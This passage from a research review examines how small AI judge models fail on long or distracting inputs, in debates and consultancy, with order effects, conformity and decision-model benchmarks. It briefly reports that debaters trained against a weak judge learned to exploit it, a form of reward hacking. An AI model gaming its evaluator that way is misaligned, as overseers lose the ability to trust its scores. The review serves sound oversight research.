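Llama-3-8B stays within 7% of the prediction. Gemma-3-4B is far off at 50 sentences, and its highest value drops from 50 to 100 sentences, although the theory predicts a rise. The values did not follow a normal distribution in Gemma-3-4B, and with 100 sentences they were not independent in either model. The agreement in Llama-3-8B is weaker evidence than it looks, because in almost any collection of data the highest of 100 values is usually further from the middle than the highest of 20. The comparison does not show how close the best distractor came to the evidence. Gemma-3-4B gave the right code in all 30 trials.

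The same model made many mistakes when some of the distractors repeated the evidence sentence with a different number. The total number of distractors was always 50, but accuracy fell from 100% with none of these rival statements to 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. Ghaffari and colleagues present this as evidence that confusable text matters more than the amount of text, which is true but shows little about how well the model handles such text. As in Liu's experiment, nothing marks one of the statements as correct. A model that picked a statement at random would be right 50%, 33% and 17% of the time with one, two and five rivals. With only 15 trials for each number of rivals, the results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

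### Attention also depends on position

Attention depends partly on a token's position, so the evidence can lose attention even when the distractors stay the same. Ghaffari and colleagues averaged the attention that each position received, regardless of the text there. In Gemma-3-4B, inputs of 20 or 50 sentences showed the U-shaped pattern familiar from *Lost in the Middle*, with more attention at the beginning and end. With 100 sentences, attention changed in a sharp step instead. Some of the model's layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, which may explain the step. Llama-3-8B has no such layers, and its attention changed smoothly with position.

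The position of the answer also affected accuracy on ordinary questions. With 20 passages, Gemma-3-4B got 52.5% of 40 questions right when the passage with the answer came first, and between 32.5% and 40.0% when it came later. When that passage stayed first, accuracy was 55.0% with 10 passages, 52.5% with 20 and 55.0% with 30. Forty questions are too few for precise estimates, but between 10 and 30 passages, the position of the evidence appeared to matter more than the number of distractors.

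### Does attention predict the errors?

If competition for attention causes the errors, the attention mass on the evidence should predict when a model fails. Liu tested this in 126,473 trials of the secret code task, using the same five small models as before and inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens. For each configuration, Liu used the short version of the input to find the eight heads that placed the most attention on the evidence. The attention mass *a*∗ is the average attention these eight heads place on the evidence, measured at the last token of the question.

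This average ranged across models from 0.51 to 0.77 in the short inputs and from 0.17 to 0.31 with competing statements. The table shows how well log(1/*a*∗) and the logarithm of the length each predict the loss, which measures how much less probable the correct code became. A value of 100% would mean a perfect straight-line fit.

| Model | Parameters | Variation in loss explained by attention | Explained by length | Slope for attention |
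|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 35% | 3% | 1.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1 billion | 35% | 2% | 3.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 58% | 5% | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 41% | 7% | 1.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 45% | 8% | 2.75 |

A slope of 1 would mean that the probability of the correct code is proportional to the attention mass on the evidence, so halving the attention would halve the probability. Qwen2.5-1.5B's slope is 2.22, so halving the attention divides the probability by about 4.7.

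A straight line is only an approximation, however. Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss stayed near zero until *a*∗ fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. Such a threshold would explain why much of the added text in these experiments is harmless. In the worked example, 32,000 tokens of filler reduced the attention mass on the evidence to 0.84, well above 0.35, while three rivals reduced it to 0.24. The other models have different thresholds, so 0.35 is not a general limit for small judges.

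Attention was still a better predictor of loss than length in longer inputs. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention explained 32% of the variation in loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% for Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2% and 3%. After accounting for attention, the number of rival statements added at most 4 percentage points to the variation explained. This would be expected if rival statements hurt performance by drawing attention away from the evidence.

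The comparison with length is a little unfair because the longest inputs in each analysis were only four times as long as the shortest, which limited how much variation length could explain. A more serious limitation is that attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation when the inputs had no rival statements. The losses on those inputs were small, so there was less to explain, but the result means that the strong relationship comes mainly from inputs with two or more codes for the same noun. That relationship doesn't show that attention accounts for the errors small models make when they read hard distractors or ordinary prose.

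Liu calls the findings predictive, not causal, because the study measured attention and loss in the same run and never changed the attention. A rival statement might separately reduce attention to the evidence and the probability of the correct code. It attracts attention because it resembles the evidence, and it makes the correct code less probable because it offers another code that fits the question equally well. If the model favored the rival for some other reason, it might also attend to it more as a result.

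Many heads place much of their attention on the first few tokens of an input, whatever those tokens are, and Liu did not remove this part before computing the shares. A fall in *a*∗ could therefore mean that attention moved to the start of the input rather than to a rival.

The theory also doesn't explain why masked filler made Qwen2.5-1.5B much less accurate, since the filler received no attention and so couldn't compete with the evidence. The jump in position numbers may have lowered the score of the evidence, or it may have disrupted the model in a way unrelated to attention shares.

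### Switching off the heads that copy

Niu and colleagues changed how the model works rather than only measuring its attention. Their inputs contained no evidence, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in training. They looked for the attention heads responsible for contextual entrainment, the tendency of any word in the input to become more probable as an answer.

Earlier research identified attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If the input contains "A B" and later "A" again, these heads raise the probability of "B". Contextual entrainment does not require such repetition, and Niu and colleagues call the heads responsible for it "entrainment heads".

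To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that sets its output to zero. They trained the switches to maximize how far the correct word scored above the distracting one, with a penalty to keep the number of switched-off heads low. They used 80% of the data for training and tested the result on data not used in the search. Because several heads may produce the effect together, this method can find combinations that testing heads one at a time could miss.

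For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. When the input contained a distracting capital, the correct one initially scored 7.69 points higher than the distracting one. Switching off the 36 heads widened the gap to 13.20 points and lowered the distracting capital's average rank among possible next words from about 38th to 1,290th. In one example, the input contained the statement that Moscow is the capital of Germany, followed by a question about the capital of Nigeria. The model ranked "Berlin" 2nd and "Moscow" 4th with the heads on, and 53rd and 68th with them off.

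The side effects were small. Accuracy stayed at 100% on simple arithmetic and fell by 0.2 to 3 percentage points on spelling correction and translation. The heads are probably not needed for every use of context, because those tests also required the model to follow examples in the input.

This is better evidence of a cause than Liu's correlation, because changing the heads changed the output. But it doesn't prove that the heads' function is to copy words from the input. Without any distracting text, the correct capital scored 10.76 points higher than the distracting one, so switching off the heads made the gap larger than normal. The training rewarded a larger gap, and some of the selected heads may suppress wrong capitals in general.

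The selection of attention heads is also unstable. When Niu and colleagues ran the search five times on questions about capital cities, it selected between 60 and 96 heads. Any two runs shared only about 32 to 55% of their combined heads. Different sets of heads can apparently produce a similar effect, and the data for these questions covered just 24 countries.

Each kind of fact also had its own set of heads, from 30 for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products. A developer therefore couldn't expect switching off one fixed group of heads to make a judge resist distraction on every subject. The inputs in these experiments were also only a word or a sentence long, and none contradicted the answer to the question. It is unknown whether the same heads would pick up "Curie" from a long argument about the first Nobel Prize.

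### When the evidence has attention and the answer is still wrong

High attention mass on the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. The softmax determines how much of each token's information the model passes on, but many later steps determine how the model uses it. In tests by Du and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered worse when the input was long, even though it could recite the evidence.

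Ghaffari and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It had to answer questions such as which castle belongs to a certain character, using 300 records, and to name the record that contained the answer. When all the records had the same wording but described different characters, it answered 58 of 60 questions correctly. In the other two, it named the right record but gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong record as often as it gave a wrong answer, which fits competition for attention better. Two errors are too few for a firm conclusion about GPT-4.1, but they show that a model can find the right evidence and still answer incorrectly, even in a simple lookup.

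The difference is likely to matter more when a judge reads a debate. Suppose one speaker quotes a reference book that names Röntgen, and another replies that the book is out of date and that newer research favors Curie. A judge might give the quotation plenty of attention, which it needs to do to make sense of the reply, and still pick Curie because the reply gave a reason to discount the quotation. A good judge also has to attend to the false argument in order to reject it, so low attention mass on the evidence isn't necessarily a sign of distraction. None of the attention experiments described here involved a judge or an argument, so they can't show which case is more common.

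An experimenter with access to the model's internal calculations could investigate this by measuring the attention mass on the quotation in many debates and comparing right and wrong verdicts. If it were equally high in both, competition for attention would be unlikely to explain the errors. A judge that writes out its reasoning computes new attention shares for every token it adds, so the measurement would have to cover that reasoning as well as the last token of the prompt. The judge may attend closely to the quotation early on, copy it into its notes, and then draw on the copy. A more decisive test would be to raise the quotation's attention score directly, without changing the text of the debate, and see whether the judge switches from Curie to Röntgen.

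## What happens when speakers in the text argue for an answer?

A rival statement contains only the claim that Curie won the first prize. A speaker in a debate also gives reasons to believe it, such as a passage from a biography or a complaint that the reference book naming Röntgen is out of date. The judge can't ignore these arguments as it could the council minutes, because its task is to weigh them.

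When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of supervision in 2018, they assumed that refuting a lie is easier than making it convincing. If so, the honest debater should tend to win even when the judge couldn't settle the question alone. In consultancy, no opponent refutes the lie, so the judge has to detect it without help.

A strong judge could often answer without the debaters, so a small judge is a harder test of that assumption. It has to assess arguments from a model that reasons and persuades better than it does.

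### Three small judges before and after a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested three small judges with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, on US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s, the true statement is that the government restricted a market that already existed, and the false one is that it only paid for exploratory research.

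Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, each argued for one of the two statements. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, and they wrote each turn at the same time, without seeing what the other was writing. The judge picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, so the experiment is a paired test of the kind described earlier, but without neutral filler as a control. A transcript has at most about 600 words, or about 800 tokens. In the studies of length, adding a few hundred tokens had little effect, so length is unlikely to be the main cause of any change.

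| Judge | Parameters | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All three judges did worse after reading arguments for both sides. Only Gemma's drop was statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. The other two judges dropped by 10 and 12 points, but with 100 pairs of statements, those drops could be due to chance.

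Gemma's 47.5% is close to what guessing would produce, but the results for each speaking order show that the debate did not make Gemma pick at random.

### The advantage of speaking first

Each judge read every debate in two versions, one with the argument for the true statement first in each round and one with it second. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Gemma tended to pick whichever side came first. It was not guessing, because a judge that guessed would be right about half the time in both versions.

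The two versions contain the same speeches, so neither length nor the quality of the arguments can explain a gap of about 40 points. The gap is therefore stronger evidence about the judges than the drop in the averages, which could have several causes.

Assuming that moving the true side to second place never turned a wrong verdict into a right one gives a rough estimate of how often the order decided the verdict. Under that assumption, Llama was right in both orders on 42.4% of the debates, wrong in both on 16.7%, and right in only one order on the other 40.9%. On the debates where the order made no difference, it was right 72% of the time, close to its 74.4% before the debate. The order effect can therefore account for nearly all of Llama's loss in accuracy.

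For Gemma, the same calculation gives 27.3%, 32.3% and 40.4%. Where the order made no difference, Gemma was right 46% of the time, compared with 72.3% before the debate. Something other than the order must have caused some of its errors, and the false side's arguments are the obvious candidate. The comparison is loose because the debates that the order didn't decide may have been easier or harder than the rest.

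The judge may prefer the first argument, but a habit of answering "Statement 1" could also explain the pattern. In an example that Carro and colleagues show, Debater 1 argues for Statement 1. If the labels moved along with the speeches, a judge with this habit would produce the same pattern without weighing any argument. Jayarao and colleagues found such habits in a 4-billion-parameter judge that compared two short replies, though the order of the replies changed only about one verdict in six.

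The small judges may also have had no chance to reason before answering. Carro and colleagues say they measured these judges' preferences from the odds the model gave each statement, which suggests the judges answered immediately. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, reasoning made the judge more consistent across orders, so it might also have weakened the effect here.

The order effect doesn't always favor the first speaker. In an earlier study by several of the same researchers, judges leaned toward the second speaker when the debaters took turns and the second could reply to the first within the same round. In the newer study, Claude Sonnet 4, a larger judge, showed no significant order effect. So developers can't correct for order by giving the second speaker a fixed number of extra points, and would need to measure the effect with their own judge and format.

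### Judges that start with a belief

People often come to a debate with an opinion, and Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether debate could correct a mistaken one. Most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the researchers assigned them beliefs through the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before the conversation. They told the judge that it held a certain belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, and that it should respond from this perspective. The belief was true in half the runs and false in the rest. It concerned the general topic, so the judge still had to work out which of the two debated statements fitted it.

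| Judge | Belief in the prompt | Right before the debate | Right after, true side first | Right after, true side second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | True | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | True | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | True | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | False | 44.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False | 25.2% | 45.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | False | 11.3% | 25.0% | 10.0% |

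(The last column for Llama and Gemma with a false belief follows from their results in the other order and their averages over both.)

All three judges improved when their instructions contained a true belief and the true side came first. When the true side came second, Llama fell almost to the level of guessing and Gemma far below it, even though their instructions still contained the true belief. Reordering the same speeches changed Gemma's score by 65 points.

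When the judge started with a false belief, debate corrected some of Llama's and Gemma's mistakes, but only if the side arguing for the truth came first. Qwen did worse after the debate in either order. It had followed the false belief in only about 55% of its answers before the debate, but afterwards it did so in most of the rest too, perhaps because one debater had argued for that belief.

The judges' stated confidence did not help identify these errors. Gemma reported confidence between 93.5 and 99.9 out of 100 in every condition, including those where most of its answers were wrong. Qwen's reported confidence rose as it settled on the false statement. A developer who sends only low-confidence verdicts to a person for review would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

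These results are harder to interpret than those without a planted belief. A judge that denies the existence of supersonic airliners may just be following its instructions, so a wrong verdict after a false instruction is weak evidence of distraction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts conflicted, because the judge was supposed to keep to its assigned perspective but also revise it if the arguments were strong enough. In consultancy, the final prompt for such judges also included an instruction not to rely on their general knowledge.

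Telling some small judges how to behave barely changes their accuracy. Laddha and colleagues tested six personas, including a strict one and the supportive teacher that made LLaMA-3.1-8B less accurate. With ten tokens for the verdict, accuracy varied across the six personas by 0.08 points for Qwen3-14B and by 0.55 points for Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with every persona than with none.

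Phi-4-mini, a judge with 3.8 billion parameters, was much more sensitive to the strict persona when it had room to reason. Its score dropped by 1.4 points when it could write ten tokens, but fell from 87.61% to 75.70% when it could write 8,192, apparently because its reasoning raised doubts about correct answers. Reasoning might help a small judge compare arguments, but it also adds steps at which a misleading instruction can influence the verdict.

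### How people and larger models respond

Reading debates helped people identify the true statement in the study by Carro and colleagues. Among 92 participants without expert knowledge, the share who picked it rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen changed from wrong to right, and only four from right to wrong. Among those who began with a mistaken view of the general topic, the share rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though this change was not significant on its own.

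The contrast with the small judges is partly due to their different starting points. The researchers balanced the human group so that about half held a mistaken view of the topic, which left plenty of room for improvement, while the small judges without a planted belief started at around 70%. After the debate, Llama's 62.8% and Qwen's 58.6% were still slightly higher than the human figure, but only the people had learned from the debate.

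The larger models changed less than Gemma did, and mostly not for the better:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat stronger than the judge, but not so much stronger that the judge can't follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to the debaters and the small models too far below them. People don't fit this explanation well, since the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 on these topics was presumably large too. The researchers call the idea tentative because they never varied the gap while holding everything else constant.

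They also suggest that debate helps when it provides information the judge lacks, an explanation that fits older results better. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, and debates between strong models made weaker judges more accurate. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that debate was not consistently better than asking the judge directly. A judge that already knows who won the first Nobel Prize in physics has little to gain from a debate about it, and the debate can still persuade it to give a wrong answer.

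### One adviser instead of two

Debate can lower a judge's accuracy and still be better than hearing only one side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single consultant arguing one side. It used 121 claims about COVID-19, including one about whether pregnant women have a higher risk of severe illness. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite online sources, but the judge saw only the arguments. Both formats had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

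Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after debates, about as often as the human judges (70.1%) and GPT-4o (69.8%). After consultancy, its accuracy was 19.0 points lower, at 51.7%. The consultant argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge would score 50% by always believing it. Qwen's score is therefore consistent with accepting nearly everything it read, but guessing would produce about the same score.

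A judge can't accept both sides of a debate, so it has to decide on some other basis, which could be the quality of the arguments, its own knowledge, or the order of the speakers. The 19-point gap shows that a one-sided argument is a bad basis for Qwen's verdicts, but it doesn't show that Qwen judged the claims better with a debate than it would have with no argument.

The results for human judges show how to separate the pull of an argument from mere confusion. Rahman and colleagues sorted the consultancy sessions by the judge's first answer and by the side that the consultant took:

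| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant opposed it, compared with a tenth when the consultant agreed, so the conversation did more than confuse people. Consultants were more successful when they argued for the truth, changing three quarters of the wrong answers they opposed. But more people started out right than wrong, so the consultants had more right answers to argue against, and average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

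Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern. Consultancy did not make their human participants more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. It significantly lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The researchers did not test consultancy with the small judges, so the evidence that such judges are especially vulnerable to a single adviser comes mainly from one model and one subject.

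### A critic that is free to agree

In the debates described so far, the experimenters made one side argue for a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not require either speaker to defend an answer it considered wrong, though either could be mistaken. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. A second model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. The judge then says whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

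Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could have scored well on accuracy by always approving them. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For a given verdict, such as "incorrect", let *P* be the share of those verdicts that are justified and *R* the share of incorrect solutions that receive them. The F1 score is

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

which is high only if both shares are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect".

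They also examined whether judges verified the solutions. A judge that verifies a solution works through the problem itself, for example by tracing a test case, while other judges only repeat the speakers' claims. The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had verified the solution.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Verified in consultancy | Verified in debate |
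|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing was only 7.3 points. The two judges that didn't benefit were also the ones that checked less once a critic had spoken. One of them, Qwen3-4B, is the only small model in the group, with 4 billion parameters.

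Qwen3-4B's score stayed flat even though it verified less, probably because the critic it trusted was about as accurate as its own judgment. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was only 0.7 points better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than Qwen3-4B was when it read the solution alone. With a worse critic, Qwen3-4B would have lost accuracy, and a developer who looked only at the score would not have known about this risk.

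The judge checked less often when a critic was present, and longer text did not cause the drop. When Qwen3-4B judged from the opening statements alone, it checked 61% of the time in consultancy and 25% in debate. It checked more often in the full debate than in this shorter version, so the extra rounds did not make the drop worse.

Those extra rounds brought little benefit either. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing everything after the opening statements did not measurably change the scores, and the verdicts agreed 94 to 99% of the time. This suggests that a second or third round mostly gives a small judge more text to read. Five pairings are too few to prove a general rule. The better judges were also the more capable models, so their tendency to verify may only reflect general ability.

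The value of debate may also change if the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) as the first evidence that models trained through debate are less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly than models trained on an ordinary AI judge's scores. They also cite work in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. A strong, predictable bias makes a judge easy for such debaters to exploit.

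### When several speakers agree

In the Nobel example, a third speaker sides with Curie. A judge may find this persuasive even if the speaker adds no new reason, which is known as conformity: adopting an answer because others hold it. Whether agreement should count as evidence depends on how independent the speakers are. Laddha and colleagues give a formula for panels of judges that makes this precise. If *K* judges each make errors at a rate ε, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

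(1/*K*) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]

Averaging three judges cuts the variance to a third of a single judge's if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but doesn't reduce it if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1). Likewise, three speakers who all rely on the same biography provide no more evidence than one.

Small judges share many of their errors. Laddha and colleagues had panels of three judges vote without discussion, testing all ten panels that could be formed from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4 alone.

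Every panel of three small judges that debated a student's answer was less accurate than its best member working alone. The judges first gave separate verdicts, then criticized one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy, and three copies of Phi-4-mini reached 86.92%, compared with 87.61%. The best panel of different models reached 84.52%, which was 3.29 points below its strongest member.

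That last comparison exaggerates the harm from discussion, since two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one without persuading it. The panels of identical models are a fairer test, and they lost less than a point. But the copies ran with different amounts of randomness, which may have made some initial verdicts worse. Laddha and colleagues think a confident wrong verdict can lead a judge that was right to change its answer, because a one-word verdict gives the others little to examine. All these judges had the reference answer, which should have made a wrong verdict easy to reject.

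A second speaker arguing for a solution didn't help a small judge either. Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points when Elasky and colleagues used two independent consultants instead of one. The consultants may not always have agreed, so the drop can't be attributed to conformity alone, but adding a second consultant was not a substitute for adding a critic.

Carro and colleagues measured conformity more directly, though with a larger model. They formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some a true belief and others a false one, and let them discuss each debate after reading it. Judges that were alone in their opinion changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, lone judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%.

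The majority's influence didn't depend on whether it was right. In the panels that needed no consensus, lone judges with the true belief gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in larger panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with a mix of demographic personas. One reason may be that different models make different errors, so agreement among them carries more information.

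A judge that reads a transcript may conform less than a panel member, because nobody asks it to reach agreement with the speakers. A small model may conform more than Claude Sonnet 4 did, because it has less knowledge to help it resist a majority. The tests by Laddha and colleagues don't settle this, because they didn't compare judges in the majority with those in the minority.

### Separating persuasion from distraction

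If a judge picks Curie after a debate, the wrong verdict alone doesn't reveal why. An experimenter can narrow it down by changing one feature of the transcript at a time and keeping its length the same:

| Change to the transcript | A different verdict suggests |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of the speakers | An order effect |
| Keep the claim that Curie won, but replace the reasons with filler | Persuasion by the reasons |
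| Divide one speaker's lines among three speakers | Conformity |
| Have the speakers argue about a different prize | Distraction by related text |

Carro and colleagues made only the first of these changes with small judges, and it had a very large effect. The second would show whether the arguments have any effect. If a judge picks Curie as often without the reasons as with them, the rival statement alone was enough, as it was for the models that had to find a secret code. The third keeps every word of the argument and changes only how many people seem to hold the opinion.

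Persuasion differs from the other causes because a good judge has to be open to it. There would be no point in showing a debate to a judge that never changed its verdict. Persuasion helps when it moves the judge toward the right answer. Among the human participants in the study by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected almost five answers for each one it spoiled. It corrected 13 of GPT-5.2's 198 answers and spoiled 2, but it corrected only 5 of Claude Sonnet 4's 190 answers and spoiled 17. An order effect has no such benefit, since the position of a speech carries no information about which answer is correct.

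Carro and colleagues kept their transcripts short to hold human readers' attention. The average DebateBench transcript is about 40 times as long. In transcripts of that length, the first speaker's advantage could shrink because the opening speech is further from the verdict, or grow if the model gives the most weight to the beginning of its input.

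## How reliable are small evaluators on long inputs, compared with large ones?

The debates that Carro and colleagues showed to small judges were about 800 tokens long, and most of the longer inputs described so far went to models that answered questions instead of judging. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tests judges on inputs of roughly 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, each containing a long text and two responses, from which the judge has to pick the better one. At 4,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter Kev-4B was right 78.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5. At 8,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 59.3%, while GPT-5.6 stayed above 80%.

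Size is the obvious explanation, but Kev-4B also differs from those two judges in being a decision model, which gives its verdict without writing a reply.

### How a decision model reaches a verdict

A decision model takes a text, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, built two of them from ordinary language models. Their prompt ends where the letter of the chosen option should come, and the model scores every token it could write next. Duan and colleagues keep only the scores of the option labels, such as A and B, and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function. If A stands for Röntgen and scores 3, and B stands for Curie and scores 1, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

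An instruction-tuned model computes the same kind of scores but then writes its reply token by token, so it can reason before giving a verdict, but it can also write at length without reaching one. A decision model processes the input once, so it can do neither, and its running time depends mainly on the input's length. Duan and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter model took less than a tenth of a second on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens. Decision models with 27 billion parameters took several seconds on inputs near 16,000 tokens.

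The training differs too. Duan and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B reason about each training question twice and averaged its final probabilities. They then trained the same model to give those averages without reasoning. They did the same with Qwen3.8-27B and called the trained models SII-Decision-4B and SII-Decision-27B. Kev-4B comes from the same 4-billion-parameter base model as Qwen3.5-4B, but its developer trained it on other material, including classification data and consumer complaints but no human preferences between responses.

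Jev, the commercial model that made this approach popular, has no published size, so its results can't count as evidence about small judges.

### Two responses to a long text

The long inputs come from LongRewardBench, which covers seven kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the 216 inputs that fit within Kev-4B's limit of 65,536 tokens. Kev-4B and DReX v1.5 are the only small models in the table.

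| Judge | Parameters | 4K tokens (59 inputs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 4 billion | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |
| DReX v1.5 | 9 billion | 72.9 | 54.2 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 44.4 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 27 billion | 76.3 | 71.2 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 88.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not published | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | not published | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
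| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | not published | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |

Kev-4B's 44.4% at 64,000 tokens is four correct verdicts out of nine, too small a sample to be informative. Combining all 157 inputs of 8,000 tokens or more gives a more reliable comparison. Kev-4B was right on 89 of them, or 57%, which random guessing could plausibly match. GPT-5.6 was right on 126, or 80%.

The size of the first drop is also uncertain. With 59 inputs at each length, Kev-4B's true loss between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens could be anywhere from 2 to 35 points. The inputs also differ between lengths, so the longer ones might pose harder questions. GPT-5.6 did about equally well at both lengths, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a question can be harder for a small model without being harder for a large one.

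Response order may also have caused some of Kev-4B's errors on long inputs. Swapping the two responses in short JudgeBench pairs changed Kev-4B's verdict in 38.6% of cases and GPT-5.6's in 9.7%. The scores in the table come from a single order, so they can't show how many of Kev-4B's long-input errors depended on it.

Some large judges also did worse on long inputs. Opus 5.5 was right on 69% of inputs of 8,000 tokens or more, about 10 points below its score at 4,000 tokens, even though it could reason before answering. Over all 216 inputs, Kev-4B scored 62.5%, 8.6 points below Haiku 5.5, 9.7 below Opus 5.5 and 18.5 below GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Replacing Opus with Kev-4B would therefore lose about half as much accuracy as replacing GPT-5.6.

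Large judges can also have trouble with shorter texts. In the test by Xu, Bansal and colleagues, where no text is much longer than 10,000 tokens, the best judge was OpenAI's o1, which barely reached 55%, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. (That score counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing would give about 25%.)

### Inputs that get no verdict

LongRewardBench has 27 further inputs that exceed Kev-4B's limit. Counting them as errors lowers the model's accuracy from 62.5% to 55.6%. The lower figure is appropriate for a developer who needs a verdict on every transcript, but the higher one is better for judging whether long text causes wrong verdicts, because it excludes inputs the model never processed.

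For some judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the choice changes the conclusion entirely:

| Judge | Parameters | Inputs without a verdict, of 243 | Accuracy, counting them as errors | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 4 billion | 27 | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 4.5 billion | 22 | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| Clef-flash | 9 billion | 72 | 30.9% | 43.9% |
| d1-ultra | not published | 92 | 45.9% | 73.8% |
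| Microsoft Decision-1 | not published | 86 | 45.5% | 70.4% |

D1-ultra appears to do worse than a coin toss mainly because its window of 32,000 tokens is too small for the longest inputs, which it rejected. On the inputs it accepted, it did better than Opus 5.5 did over the full set, but this comparison favors d1-ultra because the full set includes those longest inputs. Clef-flash has a more serious problem, as it did no better than guessing even on the inputs that the hosting service accepted. Pplx-flash failed on 22 requests because they exceeded the service's rate limit, which is unrelated to the model's abilities.

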